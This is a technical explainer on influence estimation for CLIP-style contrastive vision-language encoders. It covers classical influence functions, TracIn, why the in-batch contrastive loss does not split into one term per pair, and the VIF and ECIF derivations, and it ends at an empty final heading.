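# Influence Estimation for Contrastive Vision-Language Encoders Such as CLIP

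## How CLIP learns from image-text pairs and what influence means

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a method for training two neural networks together, one for images and one for text, so that matching images and captions receive similar numerical representations. OpenAI introduced it in 2021, and many "CLIP-style" encoders have followed. Influence estimation, also known as data attribution, studies how individual training examples shape what a model does. For a chosen output, an attribution method scores every training example by its effect on that output. Most attribution methods come from work on classifiers, whose training loss is a sum with one term per example. CLIP's loss does not have that form, so researchers have had to rework the methods for CLIP.

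### Two encoders and a shared space

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from public sources on the internet, without having annotators label them. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and names from English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 results per query. Each image and its caption form one *pair*, CLIP's unit of training data.

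The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. A linear map then carries each list into a shared space, where the model rescales it to length one to produce an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to generate captions word by word. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted only which words the caption contained. When they replaced the baseline's task with the easier one of matching whole captions to images, learning became another four times as efficient. CLIP's loss implements this matching task.

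### The in-batch contrastive loss

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$. The model computes the similarity of every image in the batch with every caption and divides it by a number $\tau$, the temperature:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{u_i^\top v_j}{\tau}.$$

A softmax turns a row of such scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. CLIP does this in both directions:

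$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{S_{ik}}}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{S_{kj}}}.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability the model gives to caption $j$ as the match for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch, and $q_{ij}$ is the probability it gives to image $i$ as the match for caption $j$, out of all the images. The right answers sit on the diagonal, where $i = j$, and the loss penalises low probability there:

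$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \log p_{ii} + \log q_{ii} \right).$$

(Radford and colleagues' code averages instead of summing, which divides this by $2N$ and rescales the gradient by the same factor.)

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the softmax separates close scores. Suppose an image has cosine similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with another. The right caption gets about twice the probability of the wrong one at $\tau = 0.07$, CLIP's starting value, and about 150 times the probability at $\tau = 0.01$. CLIP learns $\tau$ along with its weights. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 because training became unstable beyond that.

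Each CLIP training batch held 32,768 pairs, so each step involved more than a billion image-caption combinations, of which 32,768 were correct matches. Each pair therefore serves as a positive when the model has to match its image with its own caption, and as a negative when its image or caption is one of the wrong answers for another pair.

### What CLIP-style encoders are for

A trained CLIP model can classify images into categories for which it never saw a labelled example, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a caption such as "A photo of a dog", embeds the captions, and picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way. That matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.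 The same model was weak at counting objects and at classifying satellite images.

CLIP's training method is still in use. Mistral's *Clipstral* (2026) describes an open encoder with 1.24 billion parameters, trained with the same symmetric loss on a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs, with about 150,000 pairs per step. The encoder is used to search large image and video collections, classify images zero-shot, and curate datasets, for instance by discarding near-duplicate images. Through curation, a CLIP-style model can help determine what data other models are trained on.

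Such encoders also process images for multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model, so a fault in the encoder may well carry over. This role could shrink, because some recent models have no separate encoder, and those that have one may not need it to be pretrained. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most multimodal models still use a pretrained vision encoder, but that one trained from scratch alongside the language model does equally well for the same total compute. However, *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) found that a pretrained encoder helped small models read digits off documents.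 With a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, a Google relative of CLIP, seeing the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90%. Without the encoder, seeing the image raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points.

### The leave-one-out effect

Suppose a CLIP model assigns a suspiciously high similarity to a photograph of a woman and the caption "a photo of a nurse", and we want to know which training pairs are responsible. To make this question precise, we first choose a *model output function* $f(\theta)$, which computes a single number from the model with parameters $\theta$. This number could be the similarity itself or the loss on a test example. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev et al., 2023), which also introduces an attribution method of that name, defines attribution as assigning a score to each training example for a given model output function.

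The natural standard for such a score is a counterfactual. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters after training on everything, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ the parameters after training again without example $z$. The *leave-one-out effect* of $z$ is

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

Nobody can compute this for all of CLIP's training data. The largest Vision Transformer in Radford and colleagues' series took 12 days to train on 256 GPUs, so retraining it once for each of the 400 million pairs, one run after another on the same machines, would take about 13 million years. Random initialisation and data order can also lead two runs on identical data to different parameters, and removing one pair among hundreds of millions may have an effect far smaller than that variation.

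### The classical influence function

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into wide use in machine learning. The derivation starts from a loss that is an average over $n$ training examples, each with a term of its own:

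$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \ell(z_m, \theta).$$

Instead of deleting $z$, give its term a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, and let $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ be the parameters that minimise $R(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

This holds for every small $\varepsilon$. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

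$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. The chain rule carries the change in parameters over to the output:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, f) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

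In $R$ each example has weight $1/n$, so deleting $z$ means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. The estimated leave-one-out effect is therefore $-\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{I}(z,f)$.

The average of $n$ numbers is a case simple enough to check by hand. It minimises the squared-error loss $\ell(z,\theta) = \frac12(\theta - z)^2$, for which $H = 1$. The formula gives a shift of $-(z - \hat\theta)/n$ in the average when $z$ is removed, while the exact shift is $-(z-\hat\theta)/(n-1)$. With a hundred numbers, the estimate is one per cent too small.

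The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ accounts for the other training examples, which also pull on the parameters. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ gives the direction in which $z$ pulls. How far the parameters move depends on the curvature of the total loss, and the same pull moves them only a little where the loss curves steeply but a long way where it is nearly flat. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ divides the pull in each direction by the curvature there. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of $z$.

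$\mathcal{I}$ is the rate at which the output rises as $z$ gains weight, so removing $z$ has an effect of the opposite sign. If $f$ is the loss on a test example, a negative $\mathcal{I}$ means that $z$ is a helpful training example, and removing it should raise the loss. If $f$ is a similarity, a positive $\mathcal{I}$ means that $z$ increases the similarity. Published formulas use different sign conventions. Park and colleagues, for example, omit the minus sign.

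Koh and Liang tested the estimate against actual retraining on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, predicted and actual changes matched closely across the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, they added a constant to the Hessian's diagonal ("damping") to make it safely invertible, and the correlation across the 100 most influential images was 0.86. This result is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model at its minimum, and large networks satisfy neither condition. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews later work in which influence estimates for neural networks disagreed with exact leave-one-out retraining.

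The other obstacle is the amount of computation and memory required. For a model of Clipstral's size, $H$ would have about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid constructing $H$ by approximating the product $H^{-1}\nabla f$ directly. They need that product only once per output, after which each training example requires one gradient and one dot product. With billions of pairs, this is still a lot of computation.

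### TracIn: gradient products without the Hessian

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a method, TracIn, that drops the Hessian altogether. Consider a training step that uses a single example $z$ with step size $\eta_t$. It moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_t - \eta_t\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$. To first order, the loss on a test example $z'$ then falls by

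$$\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z',\theta_t).$$

If the two gradients point the same way, a step that helps $z$ also helps $z'$. Adding up these amounts over all the steps that used $z$ gives its total contribution. Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version uses a handful of saved copies of the model, or checkpoints, $\theta_{t_1}, \dots, \theta_{t_K}$:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z') = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_{t_k})\cdot\nabla\ell(z',\theta_{t_k}).$$

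An example with a positive score is a *proponent*, which lowered the test loss, and one with a negative score is an *opponent*, which raised it. This sign convention is the opposite of Koh and Liang's for a test loss.

TracIn also differs from leave-one-out in what it measures. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that TracIn holds the training set fixed and follows the parameters through time, while leave-one-out compares two training sets. If a dataset holds ten copies of an image, deleting one probably changes nothing, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect near zero even if the ten together matter a great deal. TracIn assigns influence to every copy. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, which is reasonable for explaining what a model learned from, but it is a drawback for predicting the effect of a single deletion.

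On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, Garima and colleagues gave a tenth of the training images wrong labels and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, against less than half for influence functions. This is good evidence that TracIn finds labelling errors, but only indirect evidence about what removing images would do. The shortcuts also have drawbacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. When Koh and Liang left the Hessian out of their own formula, in a model telling 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 was rated as helpful for recognising a test 7, although many were harmful.

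### Why influence is not resemblance

Similarity to the test image is not enough to identify influential training images, because even a near-copy may have had little effect on the final model. This can happen if the model has long classified the copy correctly or if other images provide the same information. In Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression, a training example's influence is proportional to the probability the model still gives to the wrong answer for it. An image the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence therefore has one-fiftieth the influence of an otherwise identical image at 50%.

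A training image can also be influential without resembling the test image. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish and studied a fish photograph that both classified correctly. In the simpler one, a support vector machine working on raw pixels, influence depended on similarity. Similar fish images helped, similar dog images hurt, and dissimilar images had little effect. In the other, built on a deep network, some of the most helpful training images were dogs that looked nothing like the fish and were not close to it even in the model's own features.

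### Attribution for CLIP

Both the influence function and TracIn rely on a *decomposable loss*, a sum of terms that each depend on only one training example. In CLIP's loss, every term also depends on the rest of the batch, through the denominators of $p_{ii}$ and $q_{ii}$. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng and Tang, 2024) points out that the usual derivation does not cover contrastive losses. This raises the question of whether attribution scores for CLIP can still predict the effect of removing pairs and retraining.

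Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of people in a public dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately often with crime-related and negative content. A linear fit on how often gender and social categories occur together in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. This correlation over the whole dataset does not show which pairs led a model to associate women with nursing, for example, or whether a model trained without those pairs would lose the association.

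## Why the loss of a batch cannot be split into one term per pair

The classical influence function removes a training example by reducing the weight on its term in the loss. Doing the same for a pair in a CLIP batch would require a term that contains the pair's whole contribution to the loss and depends on no other pair. No such term exists. In a batch of one pair, the softmax gives the only caption probability 1, so the loss is zero for any pair and any parameters. If the loss of a batch were a sum of one term per pair, each term would equal the loss of that pair on its own, which is zero, so every batch would have a loss of zero.

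### What deleting a pair changes

The term for matching image $i$ with its caption is

$$-\log p_{ii} = \log \sum_{k} e^{S_{ik}} - S_{ii}.$$

Deleting pair $n$ removes row $n$ and column $n$ of the score matrix, as *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) points out. The pair's own two matching terms disappear. Every other pair also loses one wrong caption and one wrong image from its denominators. For image $i$, the lost piece $e^{S_{in}}$ made up a share $p_{in}$ of the denominator, so its term falls by exactly $-\log(1-p_{in})$. The term for caption $i$ falls by $-\log(1-q_{ni})$ for the same reason. With the parameters held still, the batch loss therefore falls by

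$$\underbrace{-\log p_{nn} - \log q_{nn}}_{\text{positive role}}\;\;\underbrace{-\sum_{i \neq n}\big[\log(1-p_{in}) + \log(1-q_{ni})\big]}_{\text{negative role}}.$$

The negative part matters even in a large batch, where each pair is only one wrong answer among thousands, because it is also a wrong answer for thousands of other pairs. Since $-\log(1-x)$ is at least $x$, the negative part, averaged over pairs, is at least the average of $(1-p_{ii})+(1-q_{ii})$ at any batch size. The positive part averages close to the same amount when the model matches most pairs confidently, so in a well-trained model the two parts are about equally large on average.

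### An example with three pairs

Take a batch with the scores

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 3\\ 1 & 4 & 1\\ 3 & 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is symmetric, so each pair's image term equals its caption term, and it is enough to compute one and double it. The image terms are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{pairs 1 and 3:}\quad & \log(1 + e^{-3} + e^{-1}) = \log 1.4177 = 0.3490,\\
\text{pair 2:}\quad & \log(1 + 2e^{-3}) = \log 1.0996 = 0.0949.
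\end{aligned}$$

The total loss is $2(0.3490 + 0.0949 + 0.3490) = 1.586$. Removing pair 3 leaves four terms, each equal to $\log(1+e^{-3}) = 0.0486$, which add up to 0.194.

| Pair | Loss with pair 3 in the batch | Loss without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.698 | 0.097 | 0.601 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.097 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.698 | – | 0.698 |
| Total | 1.586 | 0.194 | 1.392 |

Pair 3's own terms account for 0.698 of the 1.392 fall. Its effect as a negative accounts for the other $0.601 + 0.093 = 0.694$, with 0.601 from pair 1 and 0.093 from pair 2. The effect on pair 1 is larger because pair 3 is a hard negative for it. The model assigns caption 3 a 26% chance of belonging to image 1, but only a 4.5% chance for image 2.

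The effects of separate deletions do not add up to the loss either. By symmetry, deleting pair 1 also lowers the loss by 1.392, and deleting pair 2 lowers it by 0.333. The three reductions sum to 3.116, almost twice the original loss. If the loss were decomposable, they would sum to exactly the original loss.

### The loss a pair has within its batch

Within a given batch, though, each pair does have a loss of its own, namely its two matching terms, and these losses add up to the batch loss. *CHIPS* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for selecting CLIP training data, defines the loss of a sample this way. This loss has a gradient, so one can use it directly in TracIn.

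But these terms leave out the pair's effect on the loss of the other pairs. Setting the weight on pair 3's two terms to zero gives a loss of 0.888, while deleting the pair gives 0.194, because zeroing the weight leaves its image and caption in place as wrong answers for pairs 1 and 2. If pair 3's image and caption had a matching score of 9 instead of 4, its own terms would shrink to 0.006, and an influence estimate based on them would be close to zero. Deleting the pair would still lower the loss of the other two by 0.694.

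The terms also include effects of other pairs. Without pair 1 in the batch, pair 3's loss would be 0.097 instead of 0.698, so most of that loss is due to pair 1. The gradient of pair 3's loss therefore partly reflects the effect of pair 1.

### Dependence on the rest of the batch

The same coupling appears in the direction of each training step. Ki and Chung (2026), in *InfCLIP*, derive the gradients of CLIP's matching probabilities. From their result, the gradient of image $n$'s own term with respect to its embedding is

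$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_{nn})}{\partial u_n} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(v_n - \sum_{k} p_{nk}\,v_k\Big).$$

Gradient descent on this term moves the image towards its own caption and away from a weighted average of all the captions in the batch. In the three-pair example, the net weight on image 1's own caption, $1-p_{11}$, is 0.295 with pair 3 in the batch and 0.047 without it. Adding pair 3 therefore makes the pull towards that caption about six times as strong, even though the image, the caption and the model are unchanged.

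Research on privacy bounds this effect in the worst case. Private training usually clips each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$ and adds noise in proportion to the most that one record could change the sum. With a decomposable loss, adding a record changes the sum by at most $C$. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, explain that adding a pair to a contrastive batch of $B$ pairs adds one gradient and can also change all $B$ existing gradients by up to $2C$ each. The bound becomes $(2B+1)C$, or $65{,}537\,C$ for a batch of 32,768. Typical effects are surely far smaller. They propose splitting the batch into groups and comparing pairs only within a group, which confines a pair's effect to its group but trains on a different loss with fewer negatives.

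With a decomposable loss, the average gradient of a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset, and a larger batch only makes the estimate less noisy. *Provable Stochastic Optimization for Global Contrastive Learning* (2022) compares the batch loss with a global loss, in which each example competes with the entire dataset, and finds that the batch gradient is a biased estimate of the global gradient. The bias arises because the gradient depends on the reciprocal of the denominator, and the average of reciprocals is generally not the reciprocal of the average. For example, denominators of 2 and 6 average 4, but their reciprocals average 1/3 rather than 1/4. *NeuCLIP* (2025) makes the same point for CLIP and uses it to explain why the usual training needs large batches. Changing the batch size therefore changes what the model is trained to do, even on average.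 The global loss would remove the dependence on batches, but it would still couple the pairs, because each pair would appear in the denominators of every other pair in the dataset.

How the data are shuffled can also affect the trained model. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) analyses training in which the same examples always share a batch. The best solution then separates non-matching images and captions unevenly, and those within a batch move further apart as batches get smaller. Reshuffling should even this out to some extent. But if CLIP's 400 million pairs are shuffled at random into batches of 32,768, any two of them have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of sharing a batch in one pass through the data. Two runs on the same data will therefore differ in which hard negatives each pair is compared with.

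It is less clear how much this affects attribution scores in practice. Ki and Chung found that the ranking produced by their score hardly changes once batches are moderately large, which is reassuring for people who want to rank the whole dataset. However, they computed the score with a higher temperature than the model's own. This spreads the probabilities over many more captions and probably makes any single companion less important.

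### What removing a pair could mean

When a loss is decomposable, deleting an example is the same as setting its weight to zero. For CLIP, however, "removing pair $n$" could mean at least three different experiments.

- *Shrink the batch.* The pair leaves, and its former companions train in a batch of $N-1$. The deletion of a row and a column describes this case.
- *Refill the batch.* Another pair takes the empty place. If the newcomer to the three-pair example scores 4 with itself and 1 with everything else, the loss falls to 0.570, not 0.194. The difference depends on the newcomer, which has nothing to do with the pair removed.
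- *Reshuffle.* The pair leaves the dataset before training starts. Even with the same random seed, the order of the remaining data may change, so that every later batch has a different membership.

Retraining experiments usually fill the removed pairs' places in the batch with other pairs. When Ki and Chung train on a selected part of a dataset, they keep the same batch size, number of steps and total number of pairs shown as for the full dataset. Training on 30% of the data therefore uses each remaining pair more than three times as often. This is a sensible way to compare datasets at equal compute, but the result reflects both the removal of some pairs and the extra repetition of the others.

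Since the outcome depends on which pairs happened to meet, the leave-one-out effect for CLIP has to be an average over runs. Write $\omega$ for the random choices in a run, namely the starting parameters and the composition of the batches. The quantity to estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[f(\hat\theta_{-z}(\omega))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[f(\hat\theta(\omega))\big].$$

This average can only be estimated by sampling. *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss* (2023) treats choosing a batch as choosing among all subsets of a given size, and for CLIP the number of such subsets has about 148,000 digits. A pair of runs, one with $z$ and one without, gives only one noisy sample.

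Deng, Tang and Ma show that leave-one-out is still meaningful when the loss couples examples. They describe a training set by a list of ones and zeros that marks which examples are present. However the loss depends on this list, one can still compare the best parameters with and without a given example. But the classical influence formula uses a derivative with respect to an example's weight, so the loss must be defined when that weight drops from 1 to, say, 0.99. A general coupled loss has no such definition, so influence functions for CLIP have to supply one.

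### Three broken assumptions

Zhuang and colleagues give three reasons why attribution methods built for classifiers rank CLIP's training pairs wrongly. They present the reasons together, but the support for each is quite different.

*Gradients that depend on all the negatives.* This is the coupling described above, and it follows from the algebra of the loss alone.

To save memory, many methods approximate the Hessian by treating the entries between blocks of parameters as zero. In CLIP, the entries linking the two encoders are generally not zero. The score $u_i^\top v_j/\tau$ is a product of an image embedding and a text embedding, so the effect of changing the image encoder depends on where the text encoder currently places the caption. How large these entries are, and whether ignoring them changes the ranking, are empirical questions. Koh and Liang's original formula avoids this problem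 because it uses the full Hessian.

Zhuang and colleagues state that the projection heads (the linear maps into the shared space) and the temperature drive the early shifts in CLIP's similarities, so computing influence over all parameters is largely unnecessary. This claim is purely empirical. On 100,000 medical pairs, they found a rank correlation of 0.83 between scores from these few parameters and scores from the full model. That supports using only these parameters, but it does not measure when or where similarities shift during training.

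Another of their experiments is evidence against including the temperature. They used different parts of the model to choose 10% of a medical dataset for further training, then measured average accuracy on 17 medical tasks. Using the text projection alone gave 26.95%, almost as high as the 27.03% from using both projections and the temperature. Using the temperature alone gave 23.83%, lower than the 24.78% from choosing pairs at random.

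### Whether SigLIP escapes

SigLIP, the Google relative of CLIP, replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for every image and caption in the batch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, define its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}\left(t\,u_i^\top v_j + b\right)}},$$

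where $z_{ij}$ is $1$ if image $i$ and caption $j$ belong together and $-1$ if they do not. The multiplier $t$ plays the part of $1/\tau$, and $b$ is a learned offset (written here with the sign used in their code). There are no shared denominators, and each term involves one image and one caption.

With the sigmoid loss, the gradient of a term no longer depends on what else is in the batch, and deleting a pair leaves every term that does not involve it unchanged, apart from the factor $1/N$. Zhai and colleagues therefore write that the loss decomposes into per-example losses, but they count each combination of an image and a caption as an example, whether or not the two belong to the same training pair. Each pair enters $2N-1$ of the $N^2$ combinations, once as a positive and $2N-2$ times as a negative. That is five of the nine terms in a batch of three, and 65,535 terms in a batch of 32,768.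 Each negative also involves a second pair, so the loss still does not decompose over pairs.

Batch size and composition also still matter. A batch has $N$ positives and $N^2-N$ negatives, so doubling its size roughly doubles the weight of the negatives relative to the positives. Zhai and colleagues dropped most of the negatives from the loss while training with a frozen image encoder and about 16,000 pairs per batch. Keeping only the hardest negatives nearly preserved the model's ImageNet accuracy, but keeping only the easiest did not work at all. So even under this loss, much of a pair's contribution as a negative depends on whether its batch contains the few images and captions that the model might confuse with its own.

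## Influence functions derived for losses that couple examples

Two methods extend influence functions to losses that do not split into one term per example. The Versatile Influence Function (VIF), by Deng, Tang and Ma, applies to any coupled loss. The Extended Influence Function for Contrastive Loss (ECIF), from *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function*, is specific to CLIP's loss. Both keep the inverse Hessian of the classical formula but replace the gradient of one example's loss with the gradient of the drop in total loss when that example is removed. VIF computes this drop exactly, while ECIF uses an approximation that is worst for hard negatives.

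### Deriving VIF

Let $b$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which examples are present, and let $\mathcal{L}(\theta, b)$ be the total loss on the examples present. The list $\mathbf{1}$ marks every example as present, and $\mathbf{1}_{-i}$ marks all except example $i$. The trained parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\mathbf{1})$. The aim is to estimate how far they would move if they minimised $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\mathbf{1}_{-i})$ instead.

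Robust statistics has a definition of influence that does not require a sum of separate terms. It treats the best parameters as a function $\theta(P)$ of the distribution $P$ of the data. Replace a small share $\varepsilon$ of $P$ with another distribution $Q$. The influence of $Q$ is the rate at which the parameters move:

$$\mathrm{IF}(P;Q) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{\theta\big((1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q\big)-\theta(P)}{\varepsilon}.$$

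The gradient of the loss is zero at the best parameters for every $\varepsilon$. Differentiating that condition, as in the classical derivation, gives

$$\mathrm{IF}(P;Q) = -H^{-1}\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}\big(\theta(P),(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q\big)-\nabla \mathcal{L}\big(\theta(P),P\big)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If $Q$ is a single training example and the loss is an average, this is Koh and Liang's formula. A coupled loss can still be a problem, because the mixture gives some examples fractional weights, and CLIP's loss is not defined for fractionally weighted examples.

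Deng, Tang and Ma get round this by replacing the limit with a finite difference. They let $Q$ be the training set without example $i$ and take $\varepsilon = 1$. The mixture is then just $Q$, so both gradients come from losses over whole examples. The estimated change in the parameters becomes

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta \;\approx\; H_{\mathcal L}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\big[\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta,\mathbf{1})-\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta,\mathbf{1}_{-i})\big],$$

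where $H_{\mathcal L}$ is the Hessian of the total loss. VIF is this quantity multiplied by $-n$, which puts it on the same scale as the classical influence function:

$$\mathrm{VIF}(i) = -\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}H_{\mathcal L}\Big]^{-1}\nabla_\theta\big[\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta,\mathbf{1})-\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta,\mathbf{1}_{-i})\big].$$

For a model output function $f$, the attribution score is $\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top\,\mathrm{VIF}(i)$. All its terms are computed from the already trained model, and standard software can compute the gradients automatically, without a new derivation for each loss.

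With a decomposable loss, every term except example $i$'s own cancels in the difference, leaving $\ell(z_i,\theta)$. Since $H_{\mathcal L}/n$ is the Hessian of the average loss, VIF is then exactly the classical formula, $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$. The finite step introduces no error here because the gradient of an average is linear in the example weights, so the slope is the same for any step length. With a coupled loss, the slope depends on the step length, and VIF uses the step that removes the example completely from the training set.

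VIF is also close to one step of Newton's method, which minimises a function by repeatedly moving to the minimum of a quadratic fitted at the current point. A Newton step on the reduced loss would start from $\hat\theta$ and use the same gradient, but with the Hessian of the reduced loss. VIF uses the Hessian of the full loss instead, which avoids inverting a new matrix for every example. In the earlier case of estimating the average of $n$ numbers, this substitution is the only source of error. VIF divides by the full curvature $n$, which makes its estimate slightly too small, whereas dividing by the reduced curvature $n-1$ would give the exact answer.

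### What the error theorem covers

Deng, Tang and Ma applied VIF to survival analysis, node embeddings for networks, and ranking, but not to CLIP. Their theoretical result on its accuracy for a coupled loss concerns Cox regression, a standard model in medical statistics. Cox regression estimates how a patient's features $x$ raise or lower the risk of an event such as death. Whenever patient $j$ has the event, the loss compares that patient with everyone still at risk at the time:

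$$-\log\frac{e^{\theta^\top x_j}}{\sum_{k\ \text{at risk}} e^{\theta^\top x_k}}.$$

This softmax loss couples patients much as CLIP's loss couples image-text pairs. A patient is the right answer at their own event and a wrong answer at every earlier event, when they were still at risk. Statisticians have had a closed form for the limit in this model since 1985, so Deng, Tang and Ma could compare VIF with it. They prove that the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of patients.

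The difference comes from the terms for earlier events. Let $p_{ji}$ be the softmax probability of patient $i$ at patient $j$'s event. For each earlier event, the closed form contains the gradient of $p_{ji}$, while VIF contains the gradient of $-\log(1-p_{ji})$, which is larger by a factor of $1/(1-p_{ji})$. The theorem assumes that the features are bounded and that some fraction of patients is still at risk throughout the study. Every softmax denominator then has many terms of comparable size, so no $p_{ji}$ exceeds a constant divided by $n$, and the factor approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

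The theorem provides little assurance for CLIP, because a caption that the model nearly confuses with the right one can make up half of an image's softmax denominator, however many pairs the dataset contains. The theorem also compares VIF with the infinitesimal influence function, not with retraining, so a disagreement between the two does not show that VIF is wrong.

Applying VIF to CLIP is straightforward once the batches are fixed. If removing pair $n$ shrinks each batch that contains it, the difference in brackets is the fall in batch loss from the previous section, summed over those batches. The pair's role as a negative enters this fall as $-\log(1-p_{kn})$ and $-\log(1-q_{nk})$. VIF also works if another pair replaces the removed one, in which case the second loss is computed with the new pair in the batch. In the three-pair example, removing pair 3 would then lower the loss by 1.016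 instead of 1.392.

### Deriving ECIF

ECIF treats the positive and negative roles separately. The positive part follows the classical recipe. The pair's own two matching terms are

$$\mathrm{Pos}_n = -\log p_{nn}-\log q_{nn}.$$

The terms in $\mathrm{Pos}_n$ are given an extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the total loss, where $\varepsilon=-1$ deletes them. Differentiating at $\varepsilon=0$ and then setting $\varepsilon=-1$ estimates the change in the parameters as $H_{\mathcal L}^{-1}\nabla\mathrm{Pos}_n$.

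The negative part needs a different device, because the pair's entries sit inside other pairs' denominators. ECIF multiplies those entries by a number $\zeta$. At $\zeta=1$ the loss is unchanged, and as $\zeta$ falls to 0 the entries vanish. For image $k$, the logarithm of the denominator becomes

$$\log\Big(\sum_{j\neq n}e^{S_{kj}}+\zeta e^{S_{kn}}\Big)=\log\sum_j e^{S_{kj}}+\log\big(1-(1-\zeta)\,p_{kn}\big).$$

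Expanding the last term to first order around $\zeta=1$ gives $-(1-\zeta)\,p_{kn}$. Setting $\zeta=0$ then predicts a fall of $p_{kn}$ in image $k$'s loss. Captions work in the same way, so the negative part is

$$\mathrm{Neg}_n=\sum_{k\neq n}\big(p_{kn}+q_{nk}\big).$$

In practice, ECIF adds $\log\zeta$ to every score in row $n$ and column $n$ of the score matrix. This leaves the pair's own terms alone, since multiplying every entry of a softmax by the same number changes nothing. The positive part therefore needs its own weight. Together the two parts give

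$$\hat\theta_{-n}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;H_{\mathcal L}^{-1}\,\nabla\big(\mathrm{Pos}_n+\mathrm{Neg}_n\big).$$

ECIF and VIF thus have the same form for CLIP except in the negative role, where ECIF has $p$ and VIF has $-\log(1-p)$. For the Cox model, the $\zeta$ device would reproduce the closed form that statisticians already had.

### A discrepancy in the printed formula

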